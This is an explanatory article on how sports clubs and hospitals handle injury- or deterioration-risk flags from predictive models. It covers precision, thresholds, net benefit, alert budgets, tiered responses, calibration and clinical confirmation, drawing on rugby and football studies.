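# Escalation protocols for AI risk flags in medical and coaching teams

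## What a risk flag is and why the response is agreed beforehand

An escalation protocol for risk flags is a written agreement, made before the first flag appears, on who does what and by when after a predictive model marks someone as high risk. Sports teams use such models to identify athletes who may soon be injured, and hospitals use similar ones to identify patients who may soon deteriorate. The model produces only a number, so people then have to examine the athlete or patient, decide whether to change anything, keep watch for a while and decide when the matter is over.

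Suppose a football club's model scores the squad overnight, and on Thursday morning, two days before a match, one regular starter's risk score is above the club's threshold for raising a flag. The doctor wants to examine him before he trains. The physiotherapist, who treated his hamstring in the spring, wants to keep him from sprinting until the weekend. The fitness coach thinks he needs one fast session this week to be ready for Saturday. The head coach wants him in team practice to rehearse with Saturday's side. The player feels fine and wants to keep his place. Their positions are all reasonable, but they conflict, and training starts in two hours.

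### What goes into the score and what comes out

Most of the input is workload, the demand that training and matches place on an athlete. Staff measure it externally (distance, sprints, contacts) or internally (heart rate, how hard a session felt). *Machine Learning Model Development and Evaluation for Non-contact Lower Limb Injury Risk* (Leckey, van Dyk and colleagues, 2026) draws on a fairly typical mixture of data from 129 Irish professional rugby players. Wearable GPS units supplied fourteen measures, such as sprint distance and collision load. The players used a phone app to rate their sleep, appetite, fatigue, stress, muscle tightness and soreness from 0 to 10. Medical staff tested ankle movement, flexibility and groin strength, and injury records supplied the number of earlier injuries and the days since the last one. The researchers turned the workload, wellness and test data into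 running averages over 3 to 28 days and scaled them to each player's own range, so that the score reflects changes from his normal levels.

Other models use less information. *Predicting noncontact injuries of professional football players using machine learning* (Freitas, Mostafa and colleagues, 2025) used no questionnaires and combined GPS data with facts such as playing position and type of session.

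How staff can respond to a flag depends partly on which inputs most influence the model's score. In the best of the rugby models, the strongest influence was whether the next session was a match or a training session, followed by the player's injury count and the time since his last injury. Leckey and colleagues advise caution about this ranking because the model predicted poorly. A fitness coach cannot change a player's injury history, so a flag based mainly on it doesn't help him decide what to change. In the mostly football studies that *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises, by contrast, workload measures such as high-speed running and decelerations were among the most influential inputs.

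The output is a score, which lies between 0 and 1 in the football model of Freitas and colleagues. The team chooses a threshold, and a flag marks one person as having scored above it. A flag is usually called an alert when the system sends it to somebody in real time. Neither is a diagnosis. *Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Sport Performance and Health Monitoring* describes the purpose of these models as early warning, as opposed to diagnosis after an injury. The doctor on Thursday may therefore find nothing wrong, but that will not refute the flag, because it was about something that had not happened yet.

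Every score also covers a future period, called the prediction horizon. Leckey and colleagues used the next training session or match; other researchers have used a week, a month or a whole season. If the Thursday score has a next-session horizon, it covers that morning's training but not the Saturday match the head coach is asking about. A seven-day horizon includes the match and every other session that week. In *Machine learning applications in sport*, a review of 270 studies, Cattle, Johnston and colleagues (2026) identify wide prediction windows and broad definitions of injury as obstacles to clinical use. A club should at least write down which horizon and which injuries its score covers.

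### The terms in numbers

In this invented example, a model scores a squad of 25 players on each of 40 days, for a total of 1,000 athlete-days. Each score covers the player's next session.

| | Injury in the next session | No injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| No flag | 4 | 936 | 940 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often an injury happens among everyone, flagged or not (10 in 1,000, or 1%). Sensitivity is the share of injuries that the model flagged beforehand (6 of 10, or 60%). Precision is the share of flags that were followed by an injury (6 of 60, or 10%). The other 54 flags are false positives.

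People often confuse sensitivity with precision, and the mistake is serious. A head coach who hears that the model "catches 60% of injuries" may conclude that his flagged player has a 60% chance of getting hurt. The chance is actually 10%, which is ten times the squad's average but still means that nine in ten flagged players would get through the next session uninjured. Overall accuracy is a misleading guide, because this model is right on 942 of the 1,000 athlete-days, while a model that never raised a flag would be right on 990.

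Moving the threshold trades precision against sensitivity. If the club raises it until only 20 flags remain, 4 of them might precede an injury, which would raise precision to 20% and lower sensitivity to 40%. If the club lowers it until there are 200 flags, it might catch 8 of the 10 injuries at a precision of 4%. Real models have so far been much less precise than this invented one. Injuries made up 0.39% of the test observations in the rugby study and 0.20% of the observations in the football study.

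### From flag to record

The response to a flag runs through six steps.

1. Flag. The score crosses the threshold. A data analyst or sports scientist checks that the inputs are sound and passes the flag to the medical staff by a set hour. The check is worth the minute it takes: the Irish rugby records contained a groin-strength reading of 3000 where someone had meant 300.
2. Confirmation. A doctor or physiotherapist questions and examines the player, and decides whether the protocol goes on to action. Many protocols sort flags into tiers, bands of risk with a fixed response to each, such as watch, examine or restrict.
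3. Change of workload. The fitness coach turns the medical decision into an actual session, with fewer sprints, say, or a shorter one. The head coach learns what the player can do that day and plans around it.
4. Monitoring. For a fixed period, the monitoring window, the physiotherapist and the sports scientist follow the player more closely. The player's job is to report honestly how he feels.
5. Closing. A named clinician reassesses the player at the end of the window and either closes the flag, extends the window or moves the player up a tier.
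6. Record. Someone writes down the score, the findings, the action and what happened afterwards, including for the flags on which nobody acted.

The handover between the first two steps tends to get too little attention. In *Performance and healthcare team processes and structure impact player availability*, Odetoyinbo and McKay (2025) followed the ten medical and sports science staff of one club in the English Championship, the second division. The medical staff mainly handled treatment and rehabilitation, while the sports scientists monitored training load and recovery. In a club organised this way, one group raises a flag and the other needs to respond to it.

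A club also cannot assume that everyone already knows who takes part in a decision. *Return-to-Play Practices Following Hamstring Injury*, a survey of 131 top-division football teams, found that 80% shared return-to-play decisions and that medical staff led the return programme in 73%. Medical staff who responded reported less involvement by scientists and coaches than scientists did. Differences between clubs may explain part of that gap, but it is still a good reason to write down the names of those involved.

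That survey, like much of the sporting evidence on such decisions, is about return to play, the decision on when an injured athlete may compete again. A flagged player usually has no injury, so the medical case for holding him back is weaker and the pressure to play him is probably stronger.

### Why settle it in advance

The most obvious reason to agree the response beforehand is lack of time. The Championship club had an average of five days between matches and sometimes only two, and in 16 of the 28 weeks studied the gap was three days or less. Odetoyinbo and McKay report that staff held fewer meetings and worked more on their own in those periods. One club cannot establish a general pattern, but it is plausible that discussion of a flag is hardest to arrange in the weeks when players are most stretched. *The Team Physician and RTP Decision Consensus Statement* (2021) advises team physicians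 to establish the return-to-play process in the off season and to coordinate a chain of command for it.

Conflicting interests are another reason to agree the response beforehand. A team doctor owes a duty to the player but draws a salary from the club, a conflict that Waśkiewicz (2026) discusses as dual loyalty in *Reliance Management in Healthcare for Professional and Elite Athletes*. Staff at the Championship club described pressure to "win the next match" and a head coach who sometimes overrode them. According to *A Framework for Clinicians to Improve the Decision-Making Process*, the importance of the next competition and the money at stake can shift the priorities of everyone involved. In July, nobody knows whether the first flag will fall on the leading scorer before a cup final or on a reserve before a friendly, so the staff can debate the rule without a particular player in mind.

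The player's own judgement also needs protection. *Return-To-Play Decision Making in Team Sports Athletes*, a scenario-based study, found that athletes readily agree to play hurt when somebody suggests starting and seeing how the pain develops. They also readily agree to rest if told they will keep their starting place. A club can make that promise in its protocol, and players will trust it more than a coach's assurance two days before a match.

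A subtler problem is hindsight, because reviewers tend to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands graded decisions in written cases whose two versions differed only in a final sentence giving a good or a bad outcome. The same decisions scored 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, on a scale where 5 is a fail. The 191 participants in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, most of them emergency physicians, also rated care lower after a bad outcome in three cases out of four. In the invented table, a doctor who lets flagged players train will look sensible nine times out of ten and negligent the tenth, despite making the same decision on the same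 information each time. With an agreed standard, reviewers can instead judge whether the staff did what everyone had accepted beforehand.

The last reason is equal treatment. *Ready or Not*, a synthesis of practitioners' return-to-play habits, lists a group of influences that includes level of play, expectation, pressure and career implications, and that appeared in 14 of 26 studies of multidisciplinary teams. Some of these influences are legitimate, since careers matter to athletes, but they also mean that a star and a reserve with the same score can get different care. The club may rush the star back because it needs him, or protect him more because he is worth more. Changing the threshold can also lead to unequal treatment. Freitas and colleagues suggest that a team could lower its threshold early in the season and raise it before big games, accepting more risk of injury for better preparation.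 That is defensible as a policy written before the season and explained to the players, but raising the threshold midweek because the striker is over it defeats its purpose.

These claims are arguments supported by surveys and vignettes. Waśkiewicz favours standardised and documented pathways but concedes that hardly anyone has evaluated whether such safeguards work in elite sport.

### The case against a fixed rule

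A rule written in July cannot foresee the circumstances behind each flag. The flagged player may have reported terrible sleep all week because he has a new baby, or his running load may have jumped because he was covering for an injured teammate and is now going back to his usual role. Palermi, Pucciatti and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Sports Medicine*, argue more generally that a return-to-play decision weighs performance against the risk of another injury and long-term health, and that no model can fully encode that trade-off. They divide the decision into estimating the risk, interpreting it in context and deciding together with the athlete, and they think the model contributes mainly to the estimate. The 2023 update of the *Team physician consensus statement* likewise describes the decision to return to sport as ongoing, dependent on context and liable to change.

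The usual answer is a fixed default with recorded overrides. The default might be that a flagged player does no sprinting until a physiotherapist has seen him. Someone with the authority can override it in either direction, but must record a name, a time and a reason. This meets most of the objection, which is much weaker against a default that staff can override by writing one sentence than against a rule with no exceptions. The default also means that the coach has to justify sending the player out to sprint, rather than the physiotherapist having to justify holding him back. If staff override 40 of 60 flags in two months, either the threshold is wrong or the staff have stopped taking flags seriously, and the club can find out which if somebody reads the entries.

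### Why hospitals come into it

Hospitals follow the same sequence of score, alert, bedside check and response, and researchers have studied the response in trials, which sport largely lacks. Three differences limit the comparison. First, patients deteriorate on wards more often than athletes are injured in training sessions, which by itself improves precision. If the invented model above had the same sensitivity and false positive rate on a ward where 100 of every 1,000 patient-days preceded a deterioration, its precision would rise from 10% to about 55%. Second, the harm is more serious. A deteriorating patient may die, while the injuries in the Irish rugby study kept a player out for a median of 13 days. Third, clinicians have better-established treatments, such as antibiotics for a serious infection, whereas the benefit of cutting a flagged athlete's workload is much less certain. Hospital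 findings on how staff notice, delay or dismiss alerts should therefore apply to sport better than findings on whether alerts improve health.

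## How reliable flags are, and where to set the threshold

In the invented table above, one flag in ten preceded an injury. In Irish professional rugby, one in 78 did, even with the best of the five models that Leckey and colleagues compared. They tested the models much as a club would use them, with a narrow definition of injury, a horizon of one session, and months of data that the models had not seen.

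### The rugby result

Over three seasons, 2021/22 to 2023/24, 281 players appeared in matches for the four Irish provinces or the national team. The researchers kept only the 129 with complete records for the whole period, which they acknowledge may have favoured players who were available more often. They counted non-contact injuries to a muscle, ligament or tendon of the lower limb that kept the player out of the next session or match. Of 1,047 time-loss injuries, 261 met this definition. The researchers trained the models on data from before October 2023, which included 207 of these injuries, then used them to make predictions for each player's next session over the following nine months, when the other 54 occurred.

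Researchers usually summarise such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen injury case a higher score than a randomly chosen case without injury. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The counts of injuries caught in the table are calculated from the sensitivities that Leckey and colleagues report.

| Model | AUC | Injuries caught, of 54 | Precision |
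|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.58 | 22 | 0.5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.52 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 19 | 0.5% |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 9 | 1.1% |
| CatBoost | 0.66 | 8 | 1.3% |

CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had the best AUC and the best precision. It raised 626 flags in 13,833 observations, or about four per province per week. Eight flags preceded an injury and 618 did not, a ratio of about 77 false flags to each correct one. It missed the other 46 injuries. The eight injuries it flagged made up 15% of all injuries and 15% of all days lost (208 days), so they were no more serious on average than the ones it missed. Logistic regression caught many more injuries, but its precision implies roughly 4,400 flags.

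Even so, a player flagged by CatBoost was about three times as likely to get injured in the next session as the average player, whose risk was 0.39%. Eight correct flags are too few to estimate the precision closely (a rough 95% interval is 0.6% to 2.5%), but even the low end is above that average.

But that comparison makes the model look better than it is, because the model relied so much on whether a match came next. Players had 12.6 injuries per 1,000 hours in matches and 2.4 in training. At the match rate, a player who plays all 80 minutes has about a 1.7% risk of injury, which is higher than the average risk when the model raises a flag. A physiotherapist could probably do about as well without software by flagging everyone expected to play the full match. This calculation is rough, since many players come off early, but it suggests that a club should judge a model by how well it separates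 players who face the same session.

The absence of a flag was even less informative. Unflagged players got injured in 0.35% of their sessions, hardly lower than the 0.39% for all players, so staff should not treat an unflagged player as cleared.

### Why other models look better

Haller, Kranzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Injury and Illness with Machine Learning in Elite Youth Soccer*, report a precision of 11.1%, more than eight times the rugby figure. They followed 25 academy players with an average age of 16.6 for three months, using position tracking, twice-weekly blood samples, jump tests, hamstring and hip strength tests, and questionnaires every morning and evening. They trained the model on 18 players and tested it on five others, whose 300 data points included four injuries. The model raised nine flags, one of which was correct.

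With one correct flag out of nine, the model's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 48%, and a single different outcome would have changed the observed precision to 0% or 22%. The model's accuracy was 96.3%, lower than the 98.7% it would have reached with no flags. Haller and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that staff who relied on the model might become overcautious. They also found that players completed 95.7% of questionnaires in the first week but only 21.7% in the fourteenth. A threshold set on full data in September may work quite differently in December, when most of the answers are missing.

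Larger studies can report better results for reasons that have little to do with the model. *A machine learning approach to assess injury risk in elite youth football*, a study from 2020, reported a model that identified injured players with 85% precision and 85% sensitivity. The model predicted injuries over a whole season, in which half of the players got injured, so random flags would have had a precision of 50%. The figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 15% of the uninjured players. With the same sensitivity and rate of false flags, its precision at rugby's base rate of 0.39% would be about 2.2%. The football model does separate players better than the rugby model, but by much less than the gap between 85% and 1.3% precision suggests. A flag for the whole season is also of limited use to a doctor who has to decide whether a player should train on a given day.

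The same arithmetic works in the other direction. Suppose the rugby model keeps its sensitivity of 15% and its false positive rate of 4.5%, and only the reporting changes. Leckey and colleagues could have counted all 1,047 time-loss injuries or made predictions for a week of four sessions.

| Injuries counted | Horizon | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contact, lower limb, soft tissue | One session | 0.39% | 1.3% |
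| All time-loss injuries | One session | 1.6% | 5% |
| Non-contact, lower limb, soft tissue | Four sessions | 1.6% | 5% |
| All time-loss injuries | Four sessions | 6.1% | 18% |

Precision rises from 1.3% to 18% with no improvement in the model. In practice it would probably rise less, because an all-injury definition includes collisions, which workload measures cannot predict. Still, comparing two precision figures requires knowing the injury definition and prediction horizon behind each.

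Validation, or how researchers test a model on data it did not learn from, explains much of the rest. *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports Using Artificial Intelligence* includes a model from one Greek club of 25 players, with 73% sensitivity and 85% specificity (the share of uninjured cases it left unflagged). The researchers tested it by leaving out one observation at a time and training on all the others. This way, the model can learn from the same player's other days, which makes the task easier than predicting injuries next season or among another club's players.

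A worse fault is leakage, where information about the outcome gets into the inputs. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* (2026) re-examined models with perfect scores and found that their outcome labels had been built from the same measurements used to predict them. Performance fell once the researchers removed those measurements. Stricter tests tend to give results close to the rugby one. *Biomechanical and movement-quality predictors of lower-limb load-related injury in collegiate athletes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.70 under a deliberately conservative procedure. *Hamstring Strain Injury Risk in Soccer* (2025) reports 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.52, which is almost useless, to 0.84, which is good. Among 11 injury-prediction papers that Cattle and colleagues mention, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.87.

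The field has a poor record on such tests. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* cites a systematic review of 204 sports injury models that rated 98% of them at high or unclear risk of bias. Fewer than half of the studies in that review validated their models even on their own data, and none tested a model on an outside group. The record may have improved somewhat since. Of the 39 studies covered by *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Sports Injuries* (2026), 62% were at high or unclear risk of bias and 13% had an external test. The two reviews used somewhat different criteria, and the older one counted models while the newer one counted studies, so the difference between 98% and 62% may overstate the progress.

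Clubs are more likely to see a sales page than a systematic review. Multiverse Computing's *Player Injury Risk Monitor*, a commercial product that sorts footballers into low, medium and high risk for the coming week, had 33% precision and 36% sensitivity in a test on past data from the Spanish club Real Sociedad, according to the company. These would be good results, but the company also claims that one in three injuries were "accurately predicted and prevented", and a test on past data cannot show that injuries were prevented. It also calls two in three alerts "meaningful", although 33% precision means that about two in three alerts were not followed by an injury. "Meaningful" may include signs of fatigue, but the company does not define it. The company also does not give the number of injuries, the definition of injury, the base rate or the validation method. A club considering such a system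 should ask for these details, and then for a trial during its own next season with the scores hidden from staff.

### What a flag is worth

Even with a sound model, a club still has to decide which score should count as a flag. Leckey and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the F1-score, a kind of average of precision and sensitivity. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but it doesn't account for how much a false flag or a missed injury would harm the player, and a club has to consider both.

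A simple rule is to act when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

probability of injury × share of such injuries that the action prevents × days lost per injury > days that the action costs

For the rugby flags, the probability of injury is 1.3%, and the median injury kept a player out for 13 days. If the action prevents half of the injuries, which is a generous assumption, the expected saving is 0.013 × 0.5 × 13, or about 0.08 player-days per flag. That is about seven and a half minutes of a 90-minute training day. Giving the player a day off would lose about twelve times as much training time as it saves, while dropping the last few sprints of a session might save roughly as much as it loses.

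The rule also gives the probability of injury at which each response becomes worthwhile, which is the number of days the response loses divided by the number it would save if an injury were otherwise certain. Strictly, an expected value should use the mean loss, which is higher than the median because a few injuries last for months, so the table shows both. The mean was 26 days for the eight injuries the model caught.

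| Cost of the response | Probability needed, 13-day injury | Probability needed, 26-day injury |
|---|---|---|
| A whole day | 15% | 7.7% |
| A quarter of a day | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| A tenth of a day | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| A twentieth of a day | 0.8% | 0.4% |

At 1.3%, a rugby flag justifies a response that takes a twentieth of a day under either assumption about injury length. It justifies one that takes a tenth of a day only if we assume the longer injury, and it falls far short of justifying a day off.

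The 50% is the least well-supported number here. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Sports Injuries* found that studies of personalised prevention reported reductions of between 23% and 42%, but that much of the underlying research was of poor quality. It is still unclear whether cutting a flagged player's workload prevents injury at all. Doing so could even cause harm, because players in the rugby data who regularly reached higher top speeds tended to get lower risk scores. Leckey and colleagues warn against reading cause and effect into such patterns, but if regular sprinting does protect players, a club that keeps taking sprints away may be making later injuries more likely.

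The 1.3% is an average over all 626 flags, and the players who only just crossed the threshold were presumably at lower risk than those with the highest scores. The rugby data give some idea of how fast the risk falls. Scores of 0.5 or more made up 27% of all predictions, about 3,700, and 28 injuries fell among them. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would therefore add about 3,100 flags and catch 20 more injuries, a precision of only 0.6% for the extra flags. The club should stop lowering its threshold when the next flag is no longer worth its response, even if the average flag still is.

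### Net benefit

Medical researchers use a more general method for the same problem, decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It starts with the threshold probability, which *Decision curve analysis* (2023) defines as the lowest predicted probability at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. This probability shows how that person weighs the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

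The formula for net benefit uses those odds to convert false positives into the same unit as true positives:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of people or observations and p is the threshold probability. Acting on nobody gives a net benefit of zero. According to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* (2023), the highest possible net benefit equals the incidence of the event, which only a perfect model would reach.

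Leckey and colleagues did not calculate the net benefit of the 626 flags, but we can compute it from their counts. Of those flags, 8 were correct and 618 were false. If staff would respond to a 1% risk, they accept 99 needless responses for each one that reaches a player who is about to get injured. The odds are 1/99, and the net benefit is 8/13,833 − (618/13,833) × (1/99), or about 0.00013. Multiplied by 13,833, that is equivalent to catching 1.8 of the 54 injuries with no false flags. If staff would respond only at a 2% risk, they accept 49 needless responses. The odds are then 2/98 and the net benefit is −0.00033, so these staff would do better without the model.

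The sign changes at 1.3%, the precision of the flags. The table shows the formula's results for several policies, measured in injuries over the nine months.

| Policy | Threshold probability 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on the 626 flags | 5 | 2 | −5 |
| Act on every score of 0.5 or more | 9 | −9 | −48 |
| Act on everyone | −15 | −85 | −227 |

For a team that would act on a 0.5% risk because responding takes few resources, the lower threshold is best, even though it produces about 3,700 flags. If the team would act only on a risk of at least 1%, the best of these policies is the one that produces 626 flags, and at 2% it is best to do nothing. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading a full decision curve similarly, with benefit on the vertical axis and preference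 on the horizontal axis.

Net benefit and the cost rule are the same calculation. If an action prevents half of the injuries and an injury loses a player 13 days, a threshold probability of 1% corresponds to an action that loses 0.065 days, or about six minutes of a 90-minute session, and 2% corresponds to about twelve minutes. Net benefit has the advantage of working when people cannot agree on how to value an action in days. A head coach may not accept that a missed session before a cup final equals one in August, but he can still say how many needless restrictions he would accept to avoid one hamstring injury. If he and the doctor answer this before the season, and the doctor says 50 while he says five, they learn that they disagree before they have to act on a flag.

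### The alert budget

Many clubs will not have good estimates of either prevention or cost, but they know how much time their staff have. They can use this to set an alert budget, which is the number of flags staff can properly check in a week, and then choose the threshold score that produces about that many flags.

Suppose a physiotherapist can spare an hour a week, and questioning and examining one player takes fifteen minutes. The limit is then four flags a week. To set the threshold, the analyst sorts last season's scores from highest to lowest and finds the score that would have produced four flags in an average week. In the rugby data, the 626 flags happened to match this limit.

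| Flags per province per week | Injuries caught per province, of 13.5 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 24 (scores of 0.5 or more) | 7 | 0.75% |
| 89 (everyone) | 13.5 | 0.39% |

With four flags a week, the physiotherapist at one province would carry out about 156 checks in nine months, taking 39 hours, and would see two players who were about to get injured. Whether that is a good use of his time depends on what else he would do with it and whether the checks find anything. With 24 flags a week, he would need six hours a week, and the checks would probably become a formality. Leckey and colleagues expect alarm fatigue even from their 626 flags, because staff may stop responding after so many false warnings.

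Even if the club averages four flags a week, they will bunch in the crowded weeks when staff are busiest. The club could instead flag the four highest scores each week, but then it would flag four players even in a quiet week when nobody stands out, and it could not complete the list on Monday because it would not yet have Thursday's scores. It seems better to keep a fixed threshold and add a rule for weeks with too many flags. For example, staff could see the players with the highest scores first and record which flagged players they did not reach.

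The main weakness of a budget is that it does not depend on how useful the flags are. A budget of four flags a week yields four flags whether the model is excellent, poor or no better than chance. The budget should therefore limit how many people the staff review, while the cost rule limits what they may do to each person.

### Tiers and agreement between kinds of data

The main argument for tiers is that different responses are worthwhile at different probabilities, so a single threshold is rarely enough. *Building smarter surveillance* (Mayolo, Blashinsky et al., 2026) proposes low, medium and high tiers for overuse injuries in young athletes. Low-risk athletes would continue with routine monitoring. An athletic trainer would evaluate those at medium risk, adjust their training and involve their parents. A sports physician would see those at high risk and could order reduced training, physiotherapy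 or immobilisation.

Mayolo and colleagues' most useful suggestion is that no single variable should move an athlete up a tier. They would require agreement across several domains, such as load, recovery, symptoms the athlete reports, and physical maturity. *A new conceptual framework for managing hamstring injury risk in soccer* (2025) similarly advises against restricting senior players on training load data alone. Mayolo and colleagues call their tiered responses "hypothetical" and say these would need rigorous prospective validation, so the case for the rule rests on reasoning.

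For example, a second sign, such as a report of unusual tightness, might be present in 30% of players who are about to get injured and in 10% of the others. If it is independent of the score, requiring it would leave about 2.4 of the eight correct rugby flags and 62 of the 618 false ones. Precision would rise from 1.3% to 3.7%, but sensitivity would fall from 15% to about 4%. Requiring a third sign of the same strength would raise precision to about 10%, which justifies a lost day only if the likely injury is a long one. The protocol would then catch less than one injury in nine months across all four provinces.

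It therefore makes sense to require agreement between signs before restricting a player, but not before talking to him. A club could let the score alone prompt a question, and allow a restriction only when the player's answers, an examination or a separate measurement supports the flag. That evidence also has to be independent of the score. The rugby model already used players' ratings of soreness and muscle tightness, so a poor rating that had helped to produce the flag would not independently confirm it.

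### Calibration

All of these rules need a probability, but a model's score often isn't one. A model is calibrated if the events it scores at 10% happen about 10% of the time. The rugby scores were far from calibrated. A coach would naturally read a score of 0.5 or above as at least a 50% chance of injury, but only about 0.75% of those predictions preceded one.

Such a gap usually comes from the training method. Injuries are so rare that a model can do well by never predicting one, so researchers give them more influence in training. Leckey and colleagues gave injury cases extra weight. Haller and colleagues generated artificial ones, raising the number of injuries in their training data from 7 in 1,085 data points to 269 in 1,347. A model trained on data in which one case in five is an injury will produce high scores. This does not spoil the ranking of players, but it makes the score meaningless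 as a percentage chance of injury.

AUC does not detect miscalibration, because it depends only on how a model ranks people by risk. *Decision curve analysis* describes two prostate cancer models. The one with the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was partly miscalibrated, so AUC alone could not settle which one doctors should use. In sport, only 7% of the studies in the review of 204 models reported calibration. *Hamstring Strain Injury Risk in Soccer* is an exception, and found a calibration slope of 0.85, where 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

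A club can make a rough correction itself by sorting past scores into a few bands, counting how many in each band preceded an injury, and showing staff that frequency instead of the score. However, one province had only 13 or 14 injuries of the relevant kind in nine months, which is barely enough for two bands, so clubs would need to pool several seasons or share data. Until then, it is more honest to show staff a rank ("third highest in the squad today") than a percentage.

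### Separate thresholds by sex, age and level

Calibration can also differ between groups. According to Mayolo and colleagues, developers have built and tested most of these tools on elite adult men, and a score that corresponds to a 2% risk in that group may correspond to 1% or 5% in a girls' academy team. Growth alone could cause this difference. They note that in one study of elite youth footballers, the strongest predictor of overuse injury was how far a player was from his fastest phase of growth, a factor that doesn't apply to senior players. They therefore want researchers to validate models separately by sex, level of competition, degree of specialisation in one sport and stage of maturity. Rugby's head-impact alerts already use different thresholds for men and women.

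Part of the difference comes from the base rate. Injuries followed 0.39% of the observations in the Irish data and 1.3% of those in the test data from the academy that Haller and colleagues studied, although the second figure is very uncertain because it rests on four injuries. If the rugby model worked equally well in both places, its flags would have a precision of 1.3% in the Irish data and about 4% in the academy. A club that acted on the same score in both squads would be reacting to very different risks.

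A club may have two distinct reasons to set separate thresholds for different groups. If the same score means different probabilities of injury in two groups, the club should choose a different score for each so that the probability is the same. If an injury does more harm to one group, as damage to a growing bone may to a 13-year-old, the club should choose a lower probability for that group. Neither reason justifies a lower threshold for expensive players. Smaller groups also have fewer injuries, so a threshold for under-16 girls at one club may rest on two or three cases. The club may then do better to borrow a threshold from a larger group, say openly that it is borrowed, and keep the response to flags gentle.

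### Whether a weak model is worth having

Careful threshold-setting may be wasted on a model as weak as the rugby one. Moving the threshold cannot make the model better at distinguishing players who will be injured from those who won't, and with an AUC of 0.66, every trade between precision and sensitivity is poor. A club can have 77 false flags for each correct one, or more than 130 if it wants to catch half of the injuries. Leckey and colleagues conclude that such models have limited practical use and suggest that research may need to move away from yes-or-no prediction, towards tools that support clinical reasoning or assess how much workload a player can tolerate.

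This objection is right about restrictions, but it is weaker when a flag leads only to a conversation. If a physiotherapist is going to speak to four players a week anyway, then over nine months, choosing them at random would include about 0.6 players who were about to get injured, and using the model's choices would include two. Both numbers are small, but asking a player how his hamstring feels takes a minute, and he misses no training.

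But a physiotherapist doesn't choose players at random. He knows who is playing on Saturday, who came back from injury last month and who was limping on Tuesday, and the first two were among the model's strongest inputs. The Irish researchers compared five models with one another but not with a physiotherapist's own list, so it is unknown whether the model would have added anything. A club can make that comparison with little work. Each week, before he sees the scores, the physiotherapist writes down the four players he would speak to first, and the analyst keeps his list next to the model's. One season at one club will have too few injuries to show which list is better, but it will show how often they differ, and if they are nearly always the same, the club doesn't need the model.

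## Confirmation by medical staff, and who has the last word

A player flagged by the best Irish rugby model has an average risk of 1.3%, which justifies leaving out a few sprints and little else. The purpose of confirmation is to find out something about the player that was not in the model's data, and someone has to do this before the club restricts him further.

### The check, step by step

The analyst first rules out a data fault. Models like the rugby one use running averages, so a gap in the records can cause a flag days later. Suppose a winger sprints about 300 metres in every session, but his GPS unit fails in two sessions out of four and the software enters zeros. His average drops to 150 metres, so his next ordinary session looks like twice his usual load. To catch such faults, the analyst checks that every session has an entry, that the player wore his own unit, and that he filled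 in that morning's questionnaire himself. After correcting a fault, the analyst reruns the score.

Flags caused by a changed drill need different handling. If the coach has replaced a small-sided game with counterattacks over the full pitch, several players will have sprinted more than usual, and the model may flag them all on the same day. The analyst can learn little about any one player from these flags, but the extra sprinting was real, so the analyst should pass the flags on with a note about the drill.

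The physiotherapist then asks the player privately about symptoms, using an open question ("Anything sore or different this week?"), before mentioning a score. Players have reasons to keep quiet about symptoms. *Biofeedback-based return to sport* cites a survey of retired elite athletes in which 75.5% said they had put pressure on themselves to return as quickly as possible after an injury, and 33.6% named pressure from coaches. In *Factors Affecting Sport-Related Concussion Non-Disclosure in Women's Rugby*, communication seemed to be a key factor in whether players were willing to report a concussion, and the researchers want to stop making players responsible for disclosing it. A physiotherapist should therefore give more weight to a reported symptom, such as "my hamstring is tight", than to "I feel fine".

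The physiotherapist then examines the player for tenderness, pain when a muscle works against resistance, lost range of movement and differences between the two legs, and spends most of the examination on areas the player has injured before.

He compares his measurements with the player's own baseline, because a groin squeeze that is weak for the squad may be normal for this player. The comparison is useful only if the baseline is reliable. If a player's squeeze strength varies by 8% between ordinary days, a 6% drop means very little. Even a rich club may have worse baselines than its staff assume. When researchers at Manchester United audited 60 measures the club collected before each season, they had to drop 15 because too many values were missing or the measurements were too unreliable.

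Finally, the physiotherapist records one of three results.

| Result | What the check found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A symptom, an examination finding or a clear drop from the player's baseline | The fitness coach changes the player's workload |
| Not confirmed | Sound data and nothing wrong, or a data fault that explains the flag | The player trains as planned, and the entry stays in the record |
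| Uncertain | A vague complaint, a doubtful measurement or an unfinished check | A light restriction applies until a second look at a set hour |

The "uncertain" result needs that set hour, because without it busy staff will choose "uncertain" for every flag they have not had time to think about.

### Who checks, by when, and what happens if nobody does

A protocol that assigns the check to "the medical staff" is too vague, because each member can assume that another has seen the player. It should name one physiotherapist and one deputy for each day, including away days and days off.

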